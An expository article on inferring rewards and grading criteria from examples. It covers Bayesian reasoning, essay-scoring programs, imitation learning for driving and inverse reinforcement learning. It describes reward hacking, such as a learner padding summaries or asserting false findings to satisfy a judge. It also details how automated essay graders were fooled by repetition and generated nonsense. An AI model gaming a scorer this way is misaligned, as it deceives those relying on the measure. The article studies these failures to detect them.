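# Inferring Rewards and Evaluation Criteria from Examples of Desired Output

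## How examples can reveal a standard, and why they leave it open

Inferring evaluation criteria from examples means working backwards from outputs that people accept as good to the standard they apply. The outputs may be school essays, drives through traffic, chatbot answers or summaries of scientific papers. The inferred standard may be a formula, a neural network or a page of written criteria. People use it to grade further outputs or to train a machine to produce them.

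Examples are useful because people who judge well often cannot say what criteria they use. Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, described teachers who struggle to state what they want from a piece of work but easily recognise it when a student hands it in. A longer list of criteria does not obviously help. Sadler collected at least 50 from published sources for written composition alone, ranging from spelling to "flair", and many of them overlapped. He also noted that assessors may agree on a verdict for different reasons.

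Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a shared standard can be put into words. They gathered 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as upvotes on stories, decisions on patents and prizes for papers. On 42 prediction tasks, they compared a model that learned directly from the texts and judgements with models given only scores on explicit criteria. In code, mathematics, journalism and law, these models recovered at least 85% of the preference that the first model could predict. In humour, creative writing and peer review, they recovered between 61% and 85%. Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the remainder is tacit knowledge, only that the other explanations they tested fail to account for it.

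The standard may also change while someone tries to infer it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine experienced developers who graded the outputs of language models (programs that generate text), found that they needed criteria to grade the outputs but also needed to grade outputs to find their criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, both wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. The study calls this criteria drift. In *iRULER* (2026), the same process looks like an advantage, since people found flaws in their own criteria by applying them to real writing samples. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) leaves open whether people in this position are discovering what they want or merely reacting to the outputs in front of them. Either way, the choice of examples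 can shape the standard as well as reveal it.

### Copying the examples or inferring the standard

Suppose the editor of a research newsletter provides three summaries of scientific papers and says that they are good. Each summary states the main finding of its paper and is about 60 words long. These summaries are demonstrations, meaning finished outputs that show what the editor wants but not why they are good.

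A learner can copy the examples by adjusting its policy, the rule or model that produces outputs, until its own summaries resemble the editor's. Alternatively, it can first look for a reward function, a rule that gives each output a number, higher for better, and then search for a policy that earns high numbers. Reward functions are often calculated from features, which are measurable properties of an output. The two features that matter here are whether the summary states the main finding and how many words it has.

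Inferring a reward function has three advantages over copying the examples directly. First, a reward function can evaluate summaries that other people wrote, whereas a copying policy can at most measure how typical they are. Second, it may remain useful when the setting changes. If the newsletter starts to print 200-word summaries, a policy that learned to write 60-word ones is of little use, but the criterion "states the main finding" still applies. Ng and Russell made this argument for robots and other agents when they called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes. Their paper, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for inferring a reward function from behaviour that the learner assumes to be optimal. Third, a learner with the right reward function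 can surpass the demonstrator. The editor may have written the three summaries in a hurry, but a machine can draft a hundred and keep the best.

All of this depends on inferring the right standard. A learner that copies the example summaries includes the finding and matches the length, so it doesn't need to infer which of them made the summaries good. A learner that infers length as the standard and optimizes for it may omit the finding, and can then produce worse summaries than the learner that copies.

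In practice, the inferred standard is either a reward model or a rubric. A reward model is a neural network that has learned to score outputs, and its criteria are encoded in millions or billions of numerical parameters. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often with weights, that a person or a judge applies. A judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, with or without a rubric. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), a language model revises a rubric based on experts' comments, under instructions to describe what is in a document and avoid "should" statements. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but a clear criterion such as "about 60 words long" can be just as wrong.

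Whether it is wrong depends on the purpose. The underlying quality is the property that makes people want an output. A surface feature accompanies that quality in the examples but does not make an output good. If the newsletter column has room for 60 words, length is part of the quality. From here on, we assume that length is not part of it and that the editor cares only about the finding.

### Four kinds of evidence

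The editor has supplied good examples alone. Other evidence is possible, and it narrows the choice in different ways.

Graded examples include both weak and good work, each with a mark. They show what the editor turns down, but a single mark for the whole summary does not show which property earned it. Preference pairs consist of two outputs for the same task and a label for the better one. The editor does not have to keep a scale consistent from day to day, but the label does not show whether either output is good enough. The last kind is a reward that a designer wrote, such as one point for each key term from the paper. This is called a proxy reward, to distinguish it from the true reward, which is what the designer wants. The proxy is still evidence of the true reward, because the designer presumably chose it for the summaries it would produce.

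Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these as a choice from a set of options, in which the person picks options with a higher true reward more often. For a preference pair, the set is explicit and has two members. For a demonstration, the set is implicit and contains everything the person could have done. Approval of a single output is treated as a comparison with the output the person had expected. A written reward is treated as a choice among the rewards the designer could have written, judged by the behaviour each would produce.

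Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one around the rug, the choice rules out rewards under which walking over the rug is good. It leaves open whether reaching the goal matters, since both paths do so. A demonstrated path rules out more, because the person could also have stopped short of the goal but didn't. But the learner has to guess which options the person was choosing from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess leads to a worse inference. If the editor's software cuts every entry off at 60 words, longer summaries were never an option, so their absence from the examples is not evidence of the editor's taste.

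For preference pairs there is a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two outputs. Suppose summary A has a reward of 3 and summary B has a reward of 2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A in roughly 73% of comparisons. Equal rewards give 50%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 73%. Jeon and colleagues use a slightly more general version, which multiplies the difference by a number β that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 3, the model predicts that the person will choose A about 95% of the time.

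Training a reward model uses the formula in reverse, starting from the known labels and searching for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. What the model can learn depends on the pairs. If two summaries are both 60 words long and only one states the finding, the label is evidence about the finding but not about length. If the preferred summary in every pair both states the finding and is nearer to 60 words, the labels fit either criterion.

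### Why three good summaries favour the wrong rule

With good examples alone the problem is worse than a tie. Suppose that 10% of all possible summaries state the main finding and that 1% are about 60 words long. Suppose also that the editor's examples are random draws from the summaries that meet the editor's criterion, whatever that is. If the criterion is the finding, each draw comes from a pool of 10% of all summaries. If it is length, the pool is a tenth of that size, so any particular summary in it is ten times as likely to come up. For three independent draws, the evidence favours the length rule by

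(0.10 / 0.01)³ = 1,000 to 1.

The examples favor the length rule because an editor who cared only about the finding would have no reason to end up with 60 words three times in a row, so that would be a large coincidence. Under the length rule, it is a smaller coincidence that all three summaries state the finding.

Cognitive scientists call this the size principle, after Bayesian models of generalisation by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths. Among rules that fit all the examples, narrower ones are favoured, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Two more 60-word summaries from the same editor would raise the odds to 100,000 to 1, so more examples of the same kind strengthen the mistake. The principle has decent but mixed support as a description of how people generalise. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual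 domains*, found it across a varied collection of datasets. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people follow it more often when they know the examples were drawn from the category itself, but not consistently even then.

With only these three examples, and assuming random draws, a learner needs a strong prior to favour the finding rule over the length rule. A prior is how plausible the learner considered each rule before seeing the examples, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the odds from the evidence. A learner that began with no preference between the two rules ends up 1,000 to 1 in favour of length. One that began by holding the finding rule 10,000 times as plausible, because it knows what summaries are for, still favours the finding rule by 10 to 1. Most people would reach the right answer here without noticing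 that they had used such a prior, but a program that starts with only a list of features does not have one.

If the editor rejects even one 60-word summary for leaving out the finding, that eliminates the length rule, however likely the rule seemed before, provided that the rejection is not a slip. The editor might still want both properties. If the two are independent, only 0.1% of summaries have both, so the size principle favours this combined rule even more strongly.

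| Further evidence from the editor | "States the finding" | "About 60 words" | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words, no finding: rejected | survives | eliminated | survives |
| 200 words, states the finding: accepted | survives | eliminated | eliminated |
| 200 words, no finding: rejected | survives | survives | survives |

So the accepted long summary is the most useful of the three, and the rejected long one is useless, though correctly labelled. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) reports a related pattern for concepts built from simple features. When the concept required several features together, positive examples were the first to eliminate 87.5–90.1% of the competing concepts. When any one of several features was enough, negative examples were the first to eliminate 99.3–99.8% of them. The number of examples needed also depended mostly on which ones were drawn, with 72–96% of the variation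 lying between samples of examples and the rest between concepts. Sadler had already advised teachers that students need several examples of the same standard that differ on the surface, or they cannot learn which qualities the examples share.

The assumption about random draws needs as much scrutiny as the rules. If the three summaries crossed the editor's desk and the editor approved them, both rules predict the approval equally well, so the evidence gives odds of 1 to 1 and the prior is unchanged. If they came through a form that accepts only 60-word entries, the conclusion reverses. Every candidate is then about 60 words long and only a tenth of them state the finding, so three summaries that all state it favour the finding rule by 1,000 to 1. The same texts support opposite conclusions depending on how they were collected, which datasets often fail to record.

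### Four ways to check an inferred criterion

Once a learner has settled on a criterion, there are four tests of whether it has found the quality or a surface feature.

The most common test is agreement on held-out examples. The researcher sets aside some of the editor's verdicts, lets the learner infer a criterion from the rest, and counts how often the criterion matches the verdicts set aside. This catches a learner that has memorised its examples or relied on an accident of a few of them, but not one that relies on a surface feature running through the whole collection. If all the editor's good summaries have about 60 words and the bad ones do not, a rule based only on length scores 100%. Real collections have milder versions of the problem. The full model of Spangher and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.79 in predicting which stories readers on an online forum would upvote. (AUC is the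 chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen popular item above an unpopular one; guessing gives 0.5.) The figure fell by 0.05 as they controlled for up to 70 features that predicted votes without measuring quality, and the curve was heading towards 0.73. About a fifth of the model's apparent skill above guessing may therefore have come from such features, yet all of it had counted as success on held-out stories.

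A rule that relies on a surface feature is less likely to keep performing well when the setting changes. If both rules are applied to the 200-word summaries from a sister publication, the length rule rejects every good one. The test works only when the change separates the surface feature from the quality. It would detect nothing at a second newsletter whose editor also likes to write 60 words. A bad result can also mislead, because the standard itself may differ in the new setting. Where no second setting is available, researchers can approximate one by comparing only texts of similar length. Spangher and colleagues did this with several suspect features, and note that the model then predicts what people prefer among texts of equal length, which is not quite the original question.

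A more direct test is to edit a single feature and see how the score changes. The length rule gives a good summary the same score when the sentence with the finding is replaced by an equally long remark about the paper's methods, but the score collapses when 40 harmless words are added to the original. No other test ties a verdict so closely to one property, but somebody has to suspect the property first. Planting a feature gives a version of the test with a known answer. Spangher and colleagues added a footnote mark to 55% of the successful jokes in a collection and 15% of the others, and their audit flagged planted features of this kind every time. This is weaker evidence that the audit would catch features nobody thought to plant. Edits also seldom change only one feature. Sadler remarked that it may be impossible to change the vocabulary of a piece without changing its tone, in which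 case a shift in the score has two possible causes.

The remaining test is to train a learner to maximise the criterion and inspect its output. Under the length rule, the learner soon produces 60 words with no real content. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. The finding rule can be hacked too. If the judge that applies it checks only whether a summary contains a confident claim, the learner can open every summary with "The main finding is" and continue with something false. This test is useful because the learner's search exposes the flaw without anyone having to name it in advance.

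Even mild optimisation pressure of this kind, such as picking one favourite from a group of candidates, can reveal differences between models. Spangher and colleagues had two models do this. In groups of academic papers compared by citations, the full model picked the actual winner 17 percentage points more often than the model with explicit criteria. They also found that a small gap in AUC did not guarantee a small loss in selection, because the same gap causes a larger loss when the candidates' scores are close together. Training applies much stronger pressure than choosing among existing texts, since the learner can write outputs unlike any in the collection.

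Someone must still judge those outputs by some means other than the criterion being tested, or the rising score will look like progress. In the newsletter example, the editor has to read the new summaries. If no flaw turns up, that result applies only to the learner used in the test, because a more capable learner, or the same one trained for longer, may still find one.

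## Grading essays by machine from marked essays

The earliest well-documented attempt to use a computer to infer a marking standard from graded examples is Project Essay Grade (PEG), which Ellis Page started at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Teachers marked a few hundred school essays, and a program searched for a formula that would reproduce their marks.

Page knew that the program could not read, and *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967) introduced two terms to describe this problem. A trin is an intrinsic quality that a marker cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates or correlates with a trin, such as the proportion of words not on a list of common ones. In practice, Page used the teachers' overall marks as the trin, so any habit the teachers shared, including a preference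 for long essays, counted as quality.

The first trial used 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school. At least four teachers judged each essay independently. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 proxes. It then used multiple regression, which chooses a weight for each prox so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the teachers' marks. These are some of the results:

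| Prox | Correlation with teachers' marks | Weight in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
| Commas | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Paragraphs | 0.06 | −0.11 |

A weight of 0.32 means that when essay length rises by one standard deviation and the other 29 proxes stay the same, the predicted mark rises by 0.32 standard deviations. Length had the largest weight, although several other proxes correlated more strongly with the marks.

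The formula's predictions correlated at 0.71 with the teachers' marks, but this overstates its accuracy because the weights came from the same essays. For a fairer test, Page took weights from 138 essays and applied them to 138 essays by other students. He printed the correlations between five judges, four teachers and the computer, and invited readers to guess which was which. All the correlations lay between 0.44 and 0.61, so the computer's marks agreed with the teachers' about as well as the teachers' marks agreed with each other. That level of agreement is modest, since at a correlation of 0.5, one teacher's marks account for only a quarter of the variation in another's.

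By May 1967 the correlation had risen from 0.71 to about 0.77, and Page concluded that the newest programs apparently did better than an individual expert teacher. "Better" here means closer to the combined judgment of several teachers, which is steadier than any single teacher's.

Critics had told Page that a machine might grade mechanics but never originality. He therefore had 32 English teachers mark 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers for each essay. The same 30 proxes predicted creativity at least as well as mechanics, with correlations of 0.78 for creativity and 0.69 for mechanics after corrections for chance and for disagreement among the teachers. Page attributed the program's remaining difficulty with creativity to the teachers, who agreed less about it. None of the proxes measured whether an idea was original, so the program probably predicted creativity because pupils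 whom teachers found creative also wrote differently in ways that a program can count. Page acknowledged that his programs largely ignored the order of words and sentences, so shuffling an essay's paragraphs would barely have changed its mark.

He claimed only that this method simulated a marker's verdict, not that it analysed the essay itself. For that analysis, he sketched a ten-step program that would parse sentences, work out what pronouns refer to and compare the essay's content with a master essay. Four of the most important steps were far beyond existing software.

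### How length can take most of the weight

A formula can reward length even if the teacher never does. Suppose a teacher gives one point for each sound reason in an essay and ignores everything else. The program cannot recognise a reason, but it can count words and spelling errors.

| Essay | Sound reasons (= mark) | Words | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 150 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 150 | 6 |
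| C | 3 | 300 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 400 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 500 | 4 |

Multiple regression gives

predicted mark = 0.62 + 0.92 × (words / 100) − 0.08 × (spelling errors).

On the scale of Page's table, the weights are 0.90 for length and −0.10 for spelling errors. Spelling errors get little weight even though they correlate with the marks at −0.79, because essays with fewer errors also tend to be longer, and length already accounts for most of the difference in marks. Length predicts the marks well because students with more reasons needed more words to state them. If the program could count reasons, regression would give that count all the weight and give length and spelling errors none.

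The formula will match the teacher closely on further essays by students like these, so it passes a test of agreement on held-out essays. But if the writer of essay B adds 200 words of correctly spelled padding, the predicted mark rises from 1.5 to 3.4, while the teacher's mark stays at 2.

Human markers tend to give longer essays higher scores, as Education Week (1995) noted in an article on PEG's revival. By then Page was working with 1,314 essays from an exam that 33 American states used to license teachers. He still defended his method, saying that "the proxes do a good job". Reward models trained on preference pairs can pick up a bias towards length in much the same way.

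### Writers who aim at the score

In 1965, Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, published Davis's *Look Upon Ayodha*, a critique of Page's project. By 1999, ETS was using its own essay-scoring program, e-rater, according to Attali and Burstein's *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (2006).

Before relying on e-rater for the GRE, ETS researchers invited people to fool it. *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001) reports the results, which the researchers also summarize in Wendler and Bridgeman's *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (2014). The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and specialists in writing assessment. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words. For each task, the researchers asked them to write one essay that e-rater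 would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, marked the 63 essays from 1 to 6.

Of 30 attempts to score too high, 26 succeeded. In six of these the gap was only half a point, but in eight it was two points or more. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat one paragraph while slightly rewording the first sentence, substituting a few words and reordering the remaining sentences. Rambling or illogical essays also did well if they contained relevant words and complex sentences. Only 10 of 24 attempts to score too low succeeded. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 statement by the National Council of Teachers of English, adds that the underrated essays included some with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

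On the essays written to fool e-rater, the two human readers' marks correlated at 0.82, while e-rater's correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. E-rater came within one point of a human reader 65% of the time, down from 93% on ordinary essays in a companion study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students, which Wendler and Bridgeman also include. Agreement between the human readers fell only from 99% to 92%. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might fail to evaluate essays accurately if it were the only marker in a high-stakes test. ETS later added a check that sends essays with this kind of repetition to human raters.

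In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which turns one to three keywords into grammatical nonsense. They built it in four weeks, meeting once a week. According to NEPC, an education policy centre, a commercial grading program gave its essay on the keyword "privacy" 5.4 out of 6.

In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) reports submitting 38 nonsense essays to the website where ETS sold practice versions of the GRE writing test. Every essay scored between 4 and 6 out of 6. Sixteen received a 6, including one that begins "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman had made some of the essays longer by interleaving paragraphs from two texts generated from the same keywords. All but two of the top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. That fits his claim that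 e-rater rewards length, but it can't show that length made the difference unless the other 22 essays had different lengths. The high scores are harder to dismiss, because the essays had no content for a grader to reward.

### ETS's filter and the case for proxies

ETS confirmed the weakness on a far larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generated 106,239 BABEL essays for tasks from three tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version, with new features including one for text coherence, gave many of them lower scores, but Cahill and colleagues still judged the scores much too high.

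They then trained a classifier to separate BABEL essays from real ones, using the same features that e-rater uses for scoring. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. On the vocabulary feature, the BABEL essays and the real ones did not overlap at all. So the features contained enough information to expose the nonsense, but e-rater's scoring formula could not use that information because it adds up weighted features. If rare words raise the mark in such a sum, absurdly rare words raise it further. The classifier could learn that students do not write like that.

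A filter can also do harm by flagging honest work. Of 434,656 real essays, this one flagged 76 according to the paper's abstract, or 90 according to its table. Either figure is fewer than one in 4,000. Human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays a score of 1 or less, or no score. In high-stakes tests, a flagged essay goes to a human reader.

Perelman replied that the filter solves a problem nobody has, since students cannot run BABEL in an examination room. They can, however, memorise long words and pad their sentences, and a filter trained on pure nonsense may not catch that. Cahill and colleagues agree that no student is likely to write like BABEL and that essays with only some nonsense may be harder to detect, though they say it is unclear whether such essays would fool a scoring program as successfully. Because BABEL is an extreme case, they also tried a more general measure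 of how closely an essay's words are related in meaning, and they urge developers to keep watching for new tricks. They partly defend the link between length and marks, because people who write well tend to write more in timed tests, which makes length evidence of skill.

The best argument for proxies is that they are adequate as long as writers do not aim at them. The study of 1,700 applicants gives this some support. Trained raters graded samples of the applicants' undergraduate writing. A single reader's marks on the test essays correlated with those grades at 0.31, and e-rater's at 0.24. Both correlations are low, but e-rater's was not far below the reader's. A reader and e-rater together reached 0.33, compared with 0.38 for two readers.

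Small tricks may not raise scores either. Cahill and colleagues cite a 2014 ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score. This directly tests the effect of vocabulary with the content held nearly fixed, and e-rater mostly passed. Perelman objects that the experiment changed too few words, at most ten in a 200-word essay.

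Some real candidates may aim at the score. Perelman cites ETS's finding that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher, on average, than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools there might be teaching students to memorise large chunks of well-formed text. Perelman suggests another cause, which is that e-rater misses about half of all errors with articles such as "a" and "the". He also reports that e-rater gave African American candidates lower scores than human raters did, which he connects with how well it detects non-standard verb forms. If he is right about the errors, the condition in the defence is too weak. A proxy can be inaccurate even for candidates who are not aiming at the score, because the link between the prox and the trin is different for them.

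### Language models as graders

A language model can grade an essay without anyone fitting weights to a set of marks. The user typically gives it the essay and a rubric, sometimes with a few marked examples. In *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Where possible they recorded quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It is 0 when agreement is at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

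Agreement ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, and many values fell below 0.70, a common benchmark for automated scoring. In one study, it ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. Agreement tended to be higher when the model had a detailed rubric and examples, but Li and colleagues caution that they did not test this systematically. Some studies published only their best result. Human markers also disagree with each other, which may partly explain the low agreement. The review is a poor guide to current systems because the models it covers most often are GPT-4, which 32 of the studies used, and GPT-3.5.

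*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compared human and language-model marks on several collections of essays. In one of them, ASAP 2.0, the human marks correlated with word count at 0.71, so word count alone would have predicted them quite well. The machine marks followed length less closely. The study attributes the models' systematic bias mainly to strictness, since models trained to follow instructions tended to give lower marks than people did.

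A weaker correlation with length could mean that padding doesn't affect a language model's marks, or that the marks don't reflect some of the quality that longer essays really have. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that language models avoid the problem that PEG and e-rater had. Distinguishing the two explanations would require padding an essay without adding content, or swapping in rarer words as ETS did in 2014, and checking whether the model's mark changes.

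## Learning to drive from recorded driving

Unlike a program that grades other people's essays, a program that drives has to produce the behaviour itself, many times a second, and each action changes what it will see next. Its examples are recordings of people driving, which show what the driver could see at each moment and what the driver did, but not how good the driving was.

The simplest way to learn from such recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the driver's steering, accelerating and braking from the camera image at each recorded moment. On the road, the car does whatever the policy predicts the driver would have done.

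### A brake light that predicts braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses a thought experiment to show how learning to drive from recordings can fail. A car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One policy learns from images of the windscreen and dashboard, and another from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reproduce the recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

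Suppose the recording lasts one minute, with ten images a second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds, to let a pedestrian cross. The light in each image reflects what the driver did a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first image of the braking, when the light is still off, and in the first image afterwards, when it is still on. It is right in the other 598 images, which make up 99.7% of the recording. A rule based on pedestrians has to recognise people in a camera image and judge who will step out, so it will probably do worse on the recording. But when a policy that follows the light rule drives the car, the light comes on only if the policy has already braked. The light is off when the car sets off, so the policy never brakes.

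The extra information does harm because braking turns on the light, but the recordings do not show which causes the other. The two occur together whenever a person is driving, including in held-out recordings, so a test on those recordings can favour the worse policy.

De Haan and colleagues measured the effect in five simpler tasks, including the Atari games Pong and Enduro. They gave some policies the player's previous action as an extra input, shown in the games as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly, but those given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they scored lower even though their prediction error was also lower.

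De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V that compared a policy that could see the car's recent path with one that could not. The policy with the history predicted held-out driving better, but when it drove, it covered only about half the distance and averaged nearly twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely. The recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing the same thing, so a policy can predict well by repeating the driver's last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

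De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that resembles the test of editing a single feature. They train a policy that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, let it act with different subsets ignored, and keep the version that works best. In two of the tasks, a few dozen runs were enough to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. But the learner needs either a score for each run or an expert to consult, and the recordings don't provide either. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs neither, provided the researcher can choose the system's starting state.

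### Inferring what the driver was trying to do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would make the recorded driving a good choice. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned to it because they could drive competently but did not think they could write down how a good driver trades off safe distances, reasonable speed and staying in lane. They assumed that the driver's reward in any state s is a weighted sum of features:

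r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature that a person chose in advance, such as one that equals 1 when the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise. The learner has to infer each w, the weight on the corresponding feature.

Abbeel and Ng compare whole drives using feature expectations, written μ(π) for a policy π. These are the average totals of each feature over a drive, with later moments counting slightly less. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the policy's expected total reward is w·μ(π). Suppose a policy spends 70% of its time in the right lane and 2% in collision with other cars. If the weights on these features are 1 and −10, its average reward per moment is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

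Their algorithm alternates between choosing weights and training on them:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy, run it in a simulator and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. The algorithm caps the overall size of the weights, since otherwise doubling them all would double the margin.
3. If the margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
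4. Otherwise, train a new policy to maximise the reward with these weights, measure its feature expectations and return to step 2.

If the first policy crashes often and the expert never does, the new weights will penalise collisions. The next policy may avoid other cars by driving on the verge, in which case the following weights will penalise leaving the road. When the algorithm stops, no permitted weights score the expert clearly higher than every policy. A person can then inspect the policies and pick one, or the program can choose one at random at the start of each drive, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's.

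A policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the expert earns nearly the same reward. If w* stands for the expert's true weights and μ(E) for the expert's feature expectations, then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ(E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(E)‖.

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. If the length of w* is at most 1, the difference in reward cannot exceed the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. This holds whichever features the expert cares about, so the learner can match the expert's reward without finding the true weights. Similarly, a shopper who fills a basket with the same groceries as another shopper's pays the same total, even without knowing the prices.

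The shopper does need the prices to choose a replacement when the shop runs out of an item. Similarly, a car on a new road may be unable to reproduce the expert's features, and it then needs the weights to decide which of them to give up. The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the expert cares about something the list omits, the learner may fall short by an amount proportional to the omitted part of the reward.

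Abbeel and Ng first tried the method on a 128-by-128 grid where they knew the true reward. Their learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Learners that copied the expert's actions needed far more, because they had to see what the expert did in each region of the grid, while Abbeel and Ng's learner only had to work out which regions were valuable.

### Five driving styles in a simulator

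Abbeel and Ng built a simulated highway on which the learner's car travels at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other cars. It can drive in any of three lanes or off the road on either side, and leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. The researchers used 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy by inspection.

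| Style demonstrated | Driver's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | 0.234 |
| Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Drive off the road, return to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | 0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | 0.009 |

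The driver who returned to the road to hit cars and the driver who ignored other cars spent the same share of time in collisions, but their inferred weights differ, as one would hope. For the first driver, collisions have the largest of the six weights that Abbeel and Ng print. For the second, the collision weight is tiny compared with 0.81 for the middle lane.

This is encouraging, but Abbeel and Ng point out that the theory guarantees nothing about any particular set of inferred weights. For example, the collision-avoiding driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left one, but the inferred weights for those lanes are practically equal, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The theory does limit how far the learner's reward can be from the driver's. On the six printed features, this driver's feature expectations and the learner's are about 0.05 apart. So whatever weights of length 1 or less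 the driver placed on those features, the learner's average reward per moment would be within about 0.05 of the driver's. Abbeel and Ng could not report the actual reward because nobody had specified a true reward function. They judged that the learner had qualitatively reproduced each style.

### A probability for every route

*A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls the ambiguity of the reward the main problem with Abbeel and Ng's method. If all the reward weights are zero, for instance, every way of driving is optimal. Many mixtures of policies can also match the same feature expectations, and the method has no principled way to choose among them.

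Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the mixture that matches the features and otherwise spreads probability as evenly as possible. This leads to a formula:

P(route) = exp(w·φ(route)) / Z.

Here φ(route) contains the total of each feature along the route, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns. Z is the sum of exp(w·φ) over all the routes considered, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route's probability increases exponentially with its reward. An occasional strange detour is therefore improbable under the model but still possible. When there are only two routes, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model for preference pairs.

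The learner adjusts its weights by comparing the feature totals in the recorded driving with the totals the model predicts. For example, if the recorded drivers cover more motorway miles than predicted, the learner raises the weight on motorway miles. It stops when the predicted totals match the recorded ones, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies again.

Ziebart and colleagues used the method on data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments. Each route had 22 features, which counted its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns by type. After discarding trips that were too short, circular or noisy, the researchers trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

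On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The model's route matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of trips, and the fastest route did so on 43%. So travel time explained most of the taxi drivers' route choices, and the inferred weights improved the predictions modestly.

The weights apply to general properties of roads, and Ziebart and colleagues say the approach can generalise to road networks it has not encountered. But their tests used different trips on the same Pittsburgh network. The tests do show more limited transfer, since one set of weights served for many destinations.

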